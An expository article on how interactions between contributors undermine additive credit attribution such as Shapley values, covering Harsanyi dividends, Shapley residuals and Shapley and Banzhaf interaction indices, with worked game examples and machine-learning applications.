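# How interaction effects between contributors undermine additive credit attribution

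## What additive credit scores are and how they are computed

Credit attribution is the problem of dividing one outcome among the things that produced it. An additive attribution gives each contributor a single number and represents a group's effect as the sum of its members' numbers. The method comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. Machine learning researchers now use it to explain predictions, price data and look for the source of errors.

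The contributors are often input features, the separate facts that a model receives about one case. shapiq's *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, a guide to a software package for such analyses, gives the example of a house near San Francisco with a predicted price of 454,000 dollars, where the house's longitude and latitude each receive part of the credit. Contributors can also be training examples. In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) imagine 1,000 patients whose records train a model to diagnose heart disease, and ask how to compensate each patient. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) scores every neuron in a neural network for its part in the network's correct and mistaken predictions. In *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) describe games that divide a reward among reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn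 from rewards.

### Coalitions and marginal contributions

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ contributors. A coalition $S$ is any subset of $N$. The value function $v$ gives the outcome $v(S)$ when exactly the contributors in $S$ are present, whether that outcome is a price, an accuracy or a reward. By convention, $v$ is zero when nobody is present, so it measures outcomes relative to that baseline. The marginal contribution of contributor $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins it, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

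Suppose two contributors, A and B, have $v(A) = 10$, $v(B) = 20$ and $v(AB) = 50$. Together they produce 20 more than the sum of what each produces alone. A's marginal contribution is 10 if A comes first and 30 if A comes second. B's is 20 if B comes first and 40 if B comes second. Because these contributions depend on the order, it is unclear how much of the 50 to credit to A.

A common answer is the leave-one-out score, which is the drop in output when one contributor is removed and all the others are kept. It takes only one extra measurement per contributor. Here A scores 30 and B scores 40, which sum to 70, but there is only 50 to share. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a more extreme example in which a group produces 1 if every member is present and 0 otherwise. Each member's leave-one-out score is then 1, so the scores sum to the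 number of members, although the group produces only 1.

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and game theorist, proposed a solution in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it with a queue. The players line up in a random order, with every order equally likely, and a player's value is the amount he can expect to add to the players ahead of him. Two contributors can line up in two orders. In one, A adds 10 and B adds 40. In the other, A adds 30 and B adds 20. A's Shapley value is therefore 20 and B's is 30, which sum to 50.

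For any number of contributors the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the contributors after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, and there are $n!$ possible orders in total.

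Rozemberczki and colleagues work through a game with three players. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 adds 7 when it arrives first or second, but only 2 when it arrives last. It arrives last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is (7 + 7 + 2)/3, or about 5.33.

Exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation, since $n$ contributors form $2^n$ coalitions. Twenty contributors form more than a million, and computing $v$ for one coalition may require training a model. People therefore usually sample random orders of the contributors and average the marginal contributions.

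### Other weights, and the axioms behind Shapley's

Averaging over orders is one choice among many. The Banzhaf value, another index from game theory, gives every coalition the same weight, whatever its size. Both it and the Shapley value belong to a family called semivalues, which average marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The leave-one-out score puts all its weight on the largest coalition. The three rules give these results in the three-player game, where the total to divide is 25:

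| Contributor | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 | 5.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.33 | 8.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 11.33 | 11.75 | 7 |
| Sum | 25 | 26.25 | 13 |

All three rules rank the contributors in the same order here, but only the Shapley values sum to 25. The leave-one-out scores now sum to far less, because these contributors partly duplicate one another and removing any one of them lowers the total only slightly. Whether the sum matters depends on how the scores are used. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) notes that researchers designed Banzhaf scores for data and Beta Shapley, a variant of the Shapley value, to rank examples better for data selection, while the Shapley value itself matters for fair compensation.

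The usual argument for Shapley's weights is that they follow from four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to $v(N)$, the outcome with everybody present.
- Symmetry: two contributors that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a contributor that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if $v$ is the sum of two value functions, each contributor's score under $v$ is the sum of its scores under the two. Scaling a value function scales the scores by the same factor.

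Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) illustrates symmetry and the null player condition with a 100-seat parliament that needs 51 votes to pass a law. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold a single seat each. The single-seat parties can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so each scores zero. Any two of the other three parties can form a majority, so those three are interchangeable and each scores one third. The party with 5 seats gets as much credit as a party with 46 because, under the axioms, credit depends only on what a party adds to coalitions.

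Linearity is harder to defend as fair than the other axioms. Serrano considers it the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. In the proof, the other three axioms determine the scores in very simple games, where a fixed group must be complete before anything is earned, and linearity extends the result to every other game. Serrano also describes a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young that replaces linearity and the null player condition with a single requirement, that a contributor's score depend only on its own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again leaves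 only the Shapley value.

Without efficiency, the other three conditions do not guarantee uniqueness, because the Banzhaf value meets them as well as the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou nonetheless use only those three to claim that their value for data is unique up to a constant factor.

### Three things called additivity

The word "additive" has three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

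"Additive" can mean that the credit scores sum to the total, as 20 and 30 sum to 50. This property, called the efficiency axiom, doesn't determine how the total is divided, so scores of 25 and 25 or 49 and 1 would also satisfy it.

"Additive" can also mean that scores add across games, a property called linearity. Ghorbani and Zou justify it by noting that people usually measure a model's performance by summing its errors over many test cases. The value of a patient's record for predicting two test cases should then be the sum of its values for predicting each one. Linearity applies to one contributor's scores across several games and doesn't describe how the contributors within a game combine.

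Finally, it can mean that the outcome is a sum of separate effects. Each contributor $i$ brings a fixed amount $c_i$, and $v(S)$ is the total of those amounts for the members of $S$. Only this meaning is a claim about how the outcome depends on the contributors. It is false for A and B, because it would require $v(AB)$ to be 30. Where it is true, a contributor adds the same amount whichever others are present, and the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score all equal $c_i$. Some models are designed this way, such as the generalized additive models that Enouen and Liu describe in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*. These models sum the separate effects of individual features so that people can read each effect on its own.

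The axioms do not guarantee that outcomes behave this way. Shapley's theorem covers every value function, including those that stay at zero until every contributor is present. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models that have independent features. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is close to what most people would mean by its importance. The other model multiplies its features together, and each feature averages zero. If any feature is absent and averaged out, the expected product is zero, so every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. With feature values of 1, 2 and 50, the prediction is 100 and each feature scores 33.3. These scores satisfy all four axioms but do not reflect how the three features differ.

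A similar gap appears when somebody uses the scores to predict what a smaller group would do. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define an additive feature attribution as a simplified version of the original model that adds the scores of whichever features are present to a starting value. They require this simplified model to match the original when all the features are present. For A and B, it correctly gives 0 with neither present and 50 with both, but it gives 20 for A alone instead of the true 10, and 30 for B alone instead of the true 20. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, describe Shapley values as an additive approximation to the value function. The approximation is the best fit under a particular weighting of the coalitions, which they find unintuitive.

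Several critics object to additivity itself. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no clear reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that the efficiency axiom may distort attributions in such cases, and *Beyond Additivity* (2025) describes Shapley's framework as implicitly assuming an additive structure. These objections are strongest when someone reads the scores as separate effects. Someone who only has to divide a payment of 50 between A and B can accept scores of 20 and 30 without believing that A and B work independently. But they would be wrong to conclude from those scores that dropping A will reduce the payment by 20, because it will fall by 30.

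### What it means to be absent

In Shapley's own setting, it was clear what a contributor's absence meant. In one of his examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and the peasants own no land. A coalition's value is the crop it can raise, so peasants without the landlord have a value of zero.

The idea reached machine learning through statistics. As Kumar and colleagues recount, William Kruskal in 1987, and Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin in 2001, proposed dividing a linear regression's explained variance among its predictors. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko later used Shapley values to explain individual classifications. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form, and proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) as the version with the desired properties. Within three years, researchers had extended the idea to training data and neurons.

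Most models need a value for every input, so an analyst who wants to know what a model would predict without a feature must first decide how to leave that feature out. One option is to train a new model that never sees the feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews the three most popular ways to do it without changing the model. The first replaces the feature with a fixed reference value, called a baseline. The other two average the model's predictions over many values of the feature. The marginal approach draws these values from the data as a whole, while the conditional approach draws them only from cases whose remaining features resemble those of the case being explained.

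The same decision comes up for other contributors. To remove a training example, Ghorbani and Zou retrain the model without it. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which scores neurons to test networks, removes a neuron by setting its activation to zero. With a team of agents, the experimenter might remove one, leave it idle or replace it with a weaker agent.

Each of these choices creates a different value function, and therefore a different game with its own Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. When features are correlated, the marginal and conditional approaches generally disagree, and Kumar and colleagues find serious problems with both. The conditional approach can give credit to a feature that the model does not use, because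 that feature helps predict one that it does. The marginal approach feeds the model inputs that could never occur. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone creates an impossible combination, and the score then depends on the model's output for an input unlike anything in its training data. Users may not know which approach they are using. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent and in effect computes the marginal version.

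Whether there is an interaction at all can depend on how absence is defined. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and explain its prediction of 1 for the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), neither feature changes the output without the other, and each scores one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature has the same value whether it is "present" or "absent", so the second gets all the credit. The model and the prediction have not changed, but under this second baseline the outcome is a sum of separate effects, 0 and 1.

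## How joint effects disappear when they are divided among individuals

When an outcome is not the sum of contributors' separate effects, parts of it belong to groups of contributors. Game theorists can calculate those parts exactly and use them to show how a joint effect is divided among individual scores, and why very different games can have identical scores.

### Splitting an outcome into dividends

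Contributors A and B produce 10 and 20 alone and 50 together. The remaining 20 appears only when both are present, so it belongs to the pair. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, introduced such amounts, which game theorists now call Harsanyi dividends. The dividend $m(T)$ of a group $T$ is whatever the group produces beyond the dividends of its smaller subsets:

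$$m(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} m(R)$$

The calculation starts with single contributors, whose dividend is simply what they produce alone. It then moves to pairs, where $m(AB) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B)$, and on to larger groups. Moving the sum to the other side of the equation shows that the outcome of any coalition $S$ is the total of the dividends of all the groups inside it:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

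Only one set of dividends satisfies this for every coalition, because each dividend follows from $v(T)$ and the dividends of smaller groups. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, also give the direct formula, which adds and subtracts outcomes in alternation:

$$m(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R)$$

For three contributors, the joint effect, or dividend, is the outcome of all three, minus the outcomes of the three pairs, plus the outcomes of the three individuals. Any value function can be split into dividends this way. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) applies the split to the stored memories that an AI agent retrieves before answering a question, where a dividend is the value that several memories create only together.

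Dividends can be negative. In the three-player game from Rozemberczki and colleagues, the players earn 7, 11 and 14 alone but only 25 together. Players 2 and 3 have a joint dividend of −2, the other two pairs have zero, and the group of three has −5. The individual earnings sum to 32, and adding the joint dividends gives 32 − 2 − 5 = 25.

When contributor $i$ joins a coalition, the outcome changes by the dividends of all the groups that $i$ completes, meaning groups that contain $i$ and whose other members are already there. The common scores differ in how often they let $i$ complete a group:

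- A contributor's value alone includes only $m(i)$. It leaves out every joint dividend.
- The leave-one-out score has $i$ join when everybody else is present, so $i$ completes every group it belongs to and receives the whole of each dividend.
- The Shapley value averages over orders of arrival. Contributor $i$ completes $T$ only if it is the last of $T$'s members to arrive, which happens in $1/|T|$ of the orders, so each member receives $m(T)/|T|$.

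In symbols, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

This accounts for the odd totals of leave-one-out scores. For A and B, the scores sum to 70 instead of 50 because both contributors receive the pair's 20. In the three-player game, they sum to 13 instead of 25 because the −2 counts twice and the −5 counts three times. The Banzhaf value gives each member of $T$ $m(T)/2^{|T|-1}$, because a random coalition contains all the other members with probability $1/2^{|T|-1}$. This share of $m(T)$ is the same as under the Shapley value for pairs, and smaller for larger groups.

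Dividing each dividend equally among its members is a choice. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a family of rules that use other proportions, and all of them produce scores that sum to the total. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) gives the usual reason for equal shares, which is that a coalition's synergy cannot be attributed to any single member. That is a good reason not to favour one member over another, but once the 20 is split into 10 for A and 10 for B, their scores of 20 and 30 don't show that part of each depends on the other contributor.

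### Three games with the same Shapley values

The consequences are easiest to see with two contributors and an outcome of 1. In an AND game, the outcome requires both contributors, as when a safe has two locks and each person holds the key to one. In an OR game, either contributor is enough, as when two people hold copies of the same key. In a game of separate halves, each contributor produces half of the outcome whether or not the other takes part.

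| Game | Outcome with one present | Outcome with both | Dividend of the pair | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Separate halves | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In all three games, the two contributors are interchangeable and the total value is 1, so symmetry and efficiency require each Shapley value to be 1/2. But removing one contributor leaves a value of 0 in the AND game, 1 in the OR game and 1/2 in the game of separate halves. The Shapley value therefore equals the loss from removing one contributor only in the game of separate halves.

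Leave-one-out scores correctly measure the effect of removing one contributor, but adding them to estimate the effect of removing both can be wrong. In the OR game, both scores are zero, which suggests that both contributors are dispensable, yet removing both loses the entire value. In the AND game, the scores add up to a loss of 2, but there is only 1 to lose.

Joint effects between features disappear in the same way. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares two models, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. Both predict 3 for the input (1, 1, 1), and if the features are independent and average zero, each has a Shapley value of 1 in both models. But raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 increases the first prediction to 4 and the second to 5.

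Real cases often mix the two patterns. In their 2020 critique of Shapley-based explanations, Kumar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows unusually long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. The beetle in question lives at that temperature and has both mutations. Lipton argues that when people are asked why its wings are longer than another beetle's, they prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Treated as a cooperative game, the example has the same form as one in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017), where one player has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and only a complete pair sells. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the left glove and 1/6 for each right glove, so the temperature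 would get 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. The leave-one-out scores would be 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation, which matches the preference Lipton describes.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the outcome among the three causes conflicts with how people explain things. The objection is fair for the one-sixth shares given to the two mutations, because nobody can tell from them that either mutation would have been enough. It is weaker against the ranking, in which the temperature is still well ahead.

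### Zero scores for contributors that matter

In an exclusive-or (XOR) game, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two contributors is present and 0 otherwise. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end works this way. Each contributor alone has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −2. The Shapley value adds half of the pair's dividend to each contributor's own, so both contributors get zero. Yet each contributor changes the outcome whenever it joins, by +1 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second.

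The null player axiom requires that a contributor with no effect score zero, but it still allows a contributor with an effect to score zero.

*Shapley Residuals* describes a hypothetical admissions model that uses only an applicant's gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as 1 or −1. The model admits the applicant if $g + d - 2dg$ is positive, which happens only when $g$ and $d$ have different signs. A woman ($g = 1$) who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies to the same department scores 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero, the woman's gender and department each raise the expected score by 1 on their own, but together they return it to 0. This is the XOR game, so gender gets a Shapley value of zero in the explanation of her rejection.

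Partial cancellation also occurs in models trained on real data. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues fitted a small decision tree that used the light level and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. In one case, the light level was 320 and the hour was 10. The average prediction was 0.24. Fixing the light level alone raised it to 0.40. Fixing the hour alone raised it to 0.25, and then fixing the light level lowered it to 0.01. Light therefore adds 0.16 when it is fixed first and subtracts 0.24 when it is fixed second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.04. A reader who saw only that value would probably conclude that light hardly mattered, although it changed the prediction substantially in both orders.

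### How much the scores leave out

These examples arise because a game has more outcomes than scores. With $n$ contributors, there are $2^n - 1$ outcomes that can vary freely, one for every coalition except the empty one, but only $n$ scores. The Shapley formula is linear, so the games whose Shapley values are all zero form a space of dimension $2^n - n - 1$, and adding any of them to a game leaves its Shapley values unchanged. With 20 contributors, there are 1,048,575 outcomes, and games can differ in 1,048,555 dimensions without changing the 20 scores.

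*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) builds every game from unanimity games, in which the outcome is 1 if all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $1/|T|$ from the individual dividend of each member of a group $T$ of two or more turns that group's unanimity game into an invisible game. Each member gains $1/|T|$ from the group and loses $1/|T|$ of its own, so all the Shapley values are zero. With $n$ players, there are exactly $2^n - n - 1$ groups of two or more, and each gives one invisible game.

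With two contributors, every game in which both Shapley values are zero is a multiple of one game, whose outcome is −1/2 when either contributor is alone and 0 when both are present. Adding this game to one in which each contributor independently adds 1/2 gives the AND game, where the outcome is 1 only if both are present. Subtracting it gives the OR game, where the outcome is 1 if at least one is present. AND and OR therefore have the same Shapley values, 1/2 for each contributor. The XOR game, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one is present, is the zero-value game multiplied by −2, so both contributors get zero.

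A second set of scores helps only in small games. With two contributors, the Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores together determine all three outcomes, but with 20 contributors they supply at most 40 numbers for more than a million outcomes. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this dimension argument to explain why training examples with the highest scores can make a poor training set. It also notes that games in machine learning are not arbitrary, and that some have enough structure for the scores to be informative. The dimension argument proves that scores cannot identify a game in general, but it doesn't measure how far a particular game is from additive.

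One way to measure that distance is to see how well the best additive rule predicts the outcomes. Suppose each contributor is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so that every coalition is equally likely. An additive rule predicts $v(S)$ as a constant plus one coefficient for each contributor in $S$, and the best rule minimizes the average squared error. Its coefficients are the Banzhaf values, as Hammer and Holzman showed in 1992. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves this again by checking that the derivatives of the error are zero at those values.

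Suppose the outcome is 1 when $k$ contributors are all present and 0 otherwise. A general formula in Marichal and Mathonet (2010), *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, gives the share of variance that the best additive fit explains. The outcome is 1 with probability $2^{-k}$, so its variance is $2^{-k}(1 - 2^{-k})$. Each contributor's coefficient is $2^{-(k-1)}$, the chance that the other $k - 1$ are present. Whether a contributor is present has a variance of 1/4, so the $k$ contributors together explain $k \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2^{-2(k-1)} = k\,2^{-2k}$. Dividing this by the total variance gives

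$$R^2 = \frac{k\,2^{-2k}}{2^{-k}(1-2^{-k})} = \frac{k}{2^k - 1}$$

We can measure how well individual credits describe a group's results by fitting an additive model to the outcomes of all possible subsets of contributors, weighted equally, and calculating the share of variance it explains. When the outcome requires every contributor (an AND game), the best fit explains 2/3 of the variance for two contributors, 3/7 for three, 4/15 for four and about 1 percent for ten. The shares are the same when any one contributor is enough (an OR game), because the outcome then fails only when all of them are absent. For two contributors, the share is 1 if each independently produces half of the outcome, and 0 if the outcome occurs only when exactly one of them is present (XOR).

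These figures are upper limits for additive predictions, and Shapley values do worse on this measure. They come from a fit that weights the coalitions unequally and, as *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) explains, requires the scores to sum to $v(N)$. In the two-player AND game, predicting each coalition's outcome by adding Shapley values explains 1/3 of the variance instead of 2/3. With four necessary contributors, the prediction rises by 1/4 for each one present, but the outcome stays at zero until all four are present. The average squared error is then 0.25, more than four times the error from always guessing the mean.

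Uniform draws are a demanding test, however, because a typical coalition is missing about half the contributors. Marichal and Mathonet also cover contributors that are present with probabilities other than one half. If each of four necessary contributors is present 90 percent of the time, the best additive fit for those conditions explains about 85 percent of the variance, because most failures involve just one absence. In a four-player OR game under the same conditions, it explains less than half a percent, because the output is lost only when all four are missing. Additive scores can therefore work well for a system whose parts are all essential and rarely fail, but very badly for one with backups.

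### Shapley residuals

In 2021, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues proposed Shapley residuals as a warning to accompany each Shapley value. The residuals build on Stern and Tettenhorst's geometric account of the Shapley value, in which each coalition is a corner of a cube with one dimension per contributor. Each edge connects two coalitions that differ by one member, and moving along it to the larger coalition represents that member joining.

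We find A's residual by first writing A's marginal contribution on every edge where A joins and zero on every other edge. If A interacts with nobody, and so always adds the same amount, there is a game whose outcome changes along each edge by exactly these numbers. Otherwise, we use a projection to find the closest game, the one whose changes have the smallest total squared difference from these numbers. Stern and Tettenhorst proved that the outcome of this closest game with everybody present is A's Shapley value. The residual is the list of differences between the original numbers and the closest game's changes, one per edge.

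In the AND game, A adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins B. The closest game gives 1/4 for A alone, −1/4 for B alone and 1/2 for both, and the value for both is A's Shapley value. The changes in this game differ from the target by 1/4 on each of the four edges. The length of the residual is the square root of the sum of the squares of these differences, which is 1/2. The length is 0 for separate halves, 1/2 for OR and 1 for XOR.

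A residual of zero means that the contributor adds the same amount to every coalition, so its score describes its effect in all of them. A large residual means that much of its effect depends on others. A group's residual is the sum of its members' residuals, and it is zero if the group does not interact with any contributor outside it. In the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the residual of $x_1$ is zero and those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are not, but the residual of $x_2$ and $x_3$ as a pair is zero. An analyst can infer that these two features interact only with each other.

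However, the length of a residual does not show the kind of interaction. AND and OR both give 1/2, although removing A destroys the outcome under AND and changes nothing under OR. The residual's full list of values does distinguish them, because every sign is reversed, but the list has one value for each edge of the cube, which is more than ten million with 20 contributors. In their experiments, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues report only lengths, scaled to make them comparable.

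A residual can also come from dependence between features in the data, even when the model has no interaction. For example, the model $x_1 + 3x_2$ is purely additive. Suppose its two features have correlation $\alpha$ and the input is (1, 1). If the analyst averages absent features conditionally, using only cases that resemble the one in question, the Shapley values are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$, and both residuals have length $2\alpha$.

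The method also requires computing the outcome of every coalition, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. Its inventors note that nobody has tested whether residuals help people make better decisions, and that practitioners may find them as hard to interpret as Shapley values.

### Dividing a payoff fairly

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that we shouldn't expect it to do all this, because game theorists developed it for a different problem. Stern and Tettenhorst describe that problem as fair division, in which players who have cooperated must split the profits or costs. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) likewise presents the four axioms as conditions for a fair division. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the value an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. None of these descriptions implies that the value predicts what happens when a particular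 player leaves.

The defence succeeds when the scores are used for their original purpose, dividing joint earnings. Two interchangeable people who earned 1 together should receive 1/2 each, whether they needed each other or duplicated each other's work. The scores lose that distinction, but it isn't needed to divide earnings or share a fixed bill.

Even a fair division may not be acceptable to everybody. In the glove game, the Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove and one owner of a right glove 5/6 between them, but they could sell their pair for 1 without the third player. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving, and the Shapley value is not always in it.

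The defence does not extend to decisions about removal. Deciding whether to remove a contributor, or whether an outcome would have occurred without it, requires comparing $v(N)$ with the outcome when that contributor is absent. Contributors receive equal shares in both the AND and OR games, but removing one of them changes the outcome only in the AND game. Similarly, two people who caused some damage might split the repair bill equally whether or not either of them could have prevented it.

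Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the Shapley axioms provide little justification for using Shapley values to explain predictions, apart from efficiency, which ties the scores to the prediction. They prefer to choose a rule that suits the purpose. In one of their examples, a model adds two features and ignores a third, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. Shapley values give the unused feature 16 percent of the credit for the variance of the model's output. Another rule, proportional marginal effects, gives it none, and its scores also sum to the total.

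Attribution scores are an even less direct guide to changing an outcome. In their 2020 critique, Kumar and colleagues consider a model with a single input and the prediction $2 - (x-1)^2$. Someone with $x = 1$ gets 2, the highest possible prediction, and if $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the input's Shapley value is also 2. Raising $x$ further would lower the prediction, although the positive score might suggest the opposite. Interactions don't cause this failure, because the model has only one input.

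Fair division also assumes that the set of players is known. Suppose an outcome requires both A and B, so each gets 1/2. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, the game becomes the glove game, in which A gets 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each. This can be reasonable when the players are people, since A has gained a second possible partner. But if they are features of a model, only the analyst's list has changed, and the model still makes the same predictions for every case in the data. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking feature that always matches it, two auditors of the same model could report different scores for B because only one of them counted C as a separate feature.

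## Interaction indices and why they disagree

One score per contributor can't show a joint effect, so an interaction index scores groups of contributors as well as individuals, usually up to a chosen group size called the order of the explanation. With four contributors, an explanation of order two has ten scores, four for the individuals and six for the pairs.

Interaction scores can reveal effects that individual scores miss. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses an interaction index to explain how BERT, a language model, judged movie reviews. One reviewer wrote "I have Never forgot this movie". The words "Never" and "forgot" each have a negative score, but their interaction score is 0.818, which helps explain why the model rated the review as positive. In another review, which contains the phrase "only good element", "only" and "good" each have a positive score, but their interaction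 score is −0.375.

However, there are several interaction indices, and they can give different scores for the same game, sometimes with opposite signs.

### Measuring an interaction

All the indices start from the same measurement. To find out whether $i$ and $j$ interact, we compare $i$'s marginal contribution when $j$ is present with its marginal contribution when $j$ is absent. The difference is the discrete derivative of the pair at a coalition $S$ that contains neither of them:

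$$\Delta_{ij}v(S) = \bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

If the interaction between $i$ and $j$ is zero, $i$ adds the same amount to $S$ with or without $j$. A positive value means synergy and a negative one means redundancy. If contributor A produces 10 alone, B produces 20 alone, and they produce 50 together, their interaction is (50 − 20) − (10 − 0) = 20.

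With more than two contributors, the interaction between any two can depend on who else is present. In the three-player game from Rozemberczki and colleagues, players 2 and 3 earn 11 and 14 alone and 23 together, so their discrete derivative is −2 when player 1 is absent. When player 1 is present, it is (25 − 21) − (18 − 7) = −7, which means that players 2 and 3 duplicate each other more.

For three contributors, the discrete derivative is the change in a pair's derivative when the third one joins. Repeating this step gives the formula for a group $S$ of any size, measured at a coalition $T$ of other contributors:

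$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

When $T$ is empty, the discrete derivative is the group's Harsanyi dividend. A group has one discrete derivative for each coalition $T$ of the other contributors, so with 20 contributors, a pair has 262,144 of them. An interaction index condenses these into one score.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The natural way to condense them is to take an average. Guillermo Owen proposed a Shapley-style average for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. Their Shapley interaction index is

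$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T)$$

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) explains these weights using a random order. We merge the members of $S$ into one player, put all the players in a random order, and measure the discrete derivative at the coalition ahead of the merged player. In the example above, player 1 comes before players 2 and 3 half the time, so their score is the average of −2 and −7, or −4.5.

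The Banzhaf interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens also defined, gives every coalition of the other contributors the same weight, $1/2^{n-|S|}$. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) places both indices in a wider family of weighted averages. The uses it lists include explaining image-and-text models, valuing data and choosing a model's training settings.

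Consider a safe with four locks, where each of four people holds one key. The outcome is 1 if all four are present and 0 otherwise. A pair's discrete derivative is 1 when the other two people are both present, and 0 in every other case. Its score is therefore the probability that the other two are there:

- Under the Shapley interaction index, the fused pair and the other two people form a queue of three. The pair comes last in a third of the orders, so its score is 1/3.
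- Under the Banzhaf interaction index, each of the other two people is present with probability 1/2, so the pair's score is 1/4.

Grabisch and Roubens derived both indices from axioms. Three of the axioms extend linearity, symmetry and the null player condition to groups. For example, every group containing a contributor with no effect gets a score of zero. A fourth, recursive axiom fixes the scores of larger groups once the individual scores are known. Under this axiom, the score of a pair $i$ and $j$ must equal $i$'s individual score in a game where $j$ is always present, minus $i$'s individual score in a game where $j$ is always absent. The other three keyholders each have a Shapley value of 1/3 if the fourth is always at the safe and zero if the fourth never comes, so the fourth keyholder and any one of the others have a pair score of 1/3, as before.

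Neither index satisfies efficiency, which for groups means that all the scores sum to $v(N)$. The Shapley interaction index keeps the Shapley values as its individual scores, and these already sum to $v(N)$. In the safe game, the individual scores sum to 1 and the scores for the six pairs add another 2. Banzhaf scores need not sum to $v(N)$ even for individuals, which *Dimensions of Power* (2026) traces to their fixed weights. Each of the four keyholders has a Banzhaf value of 1/8, so their values sum to only 1/2.

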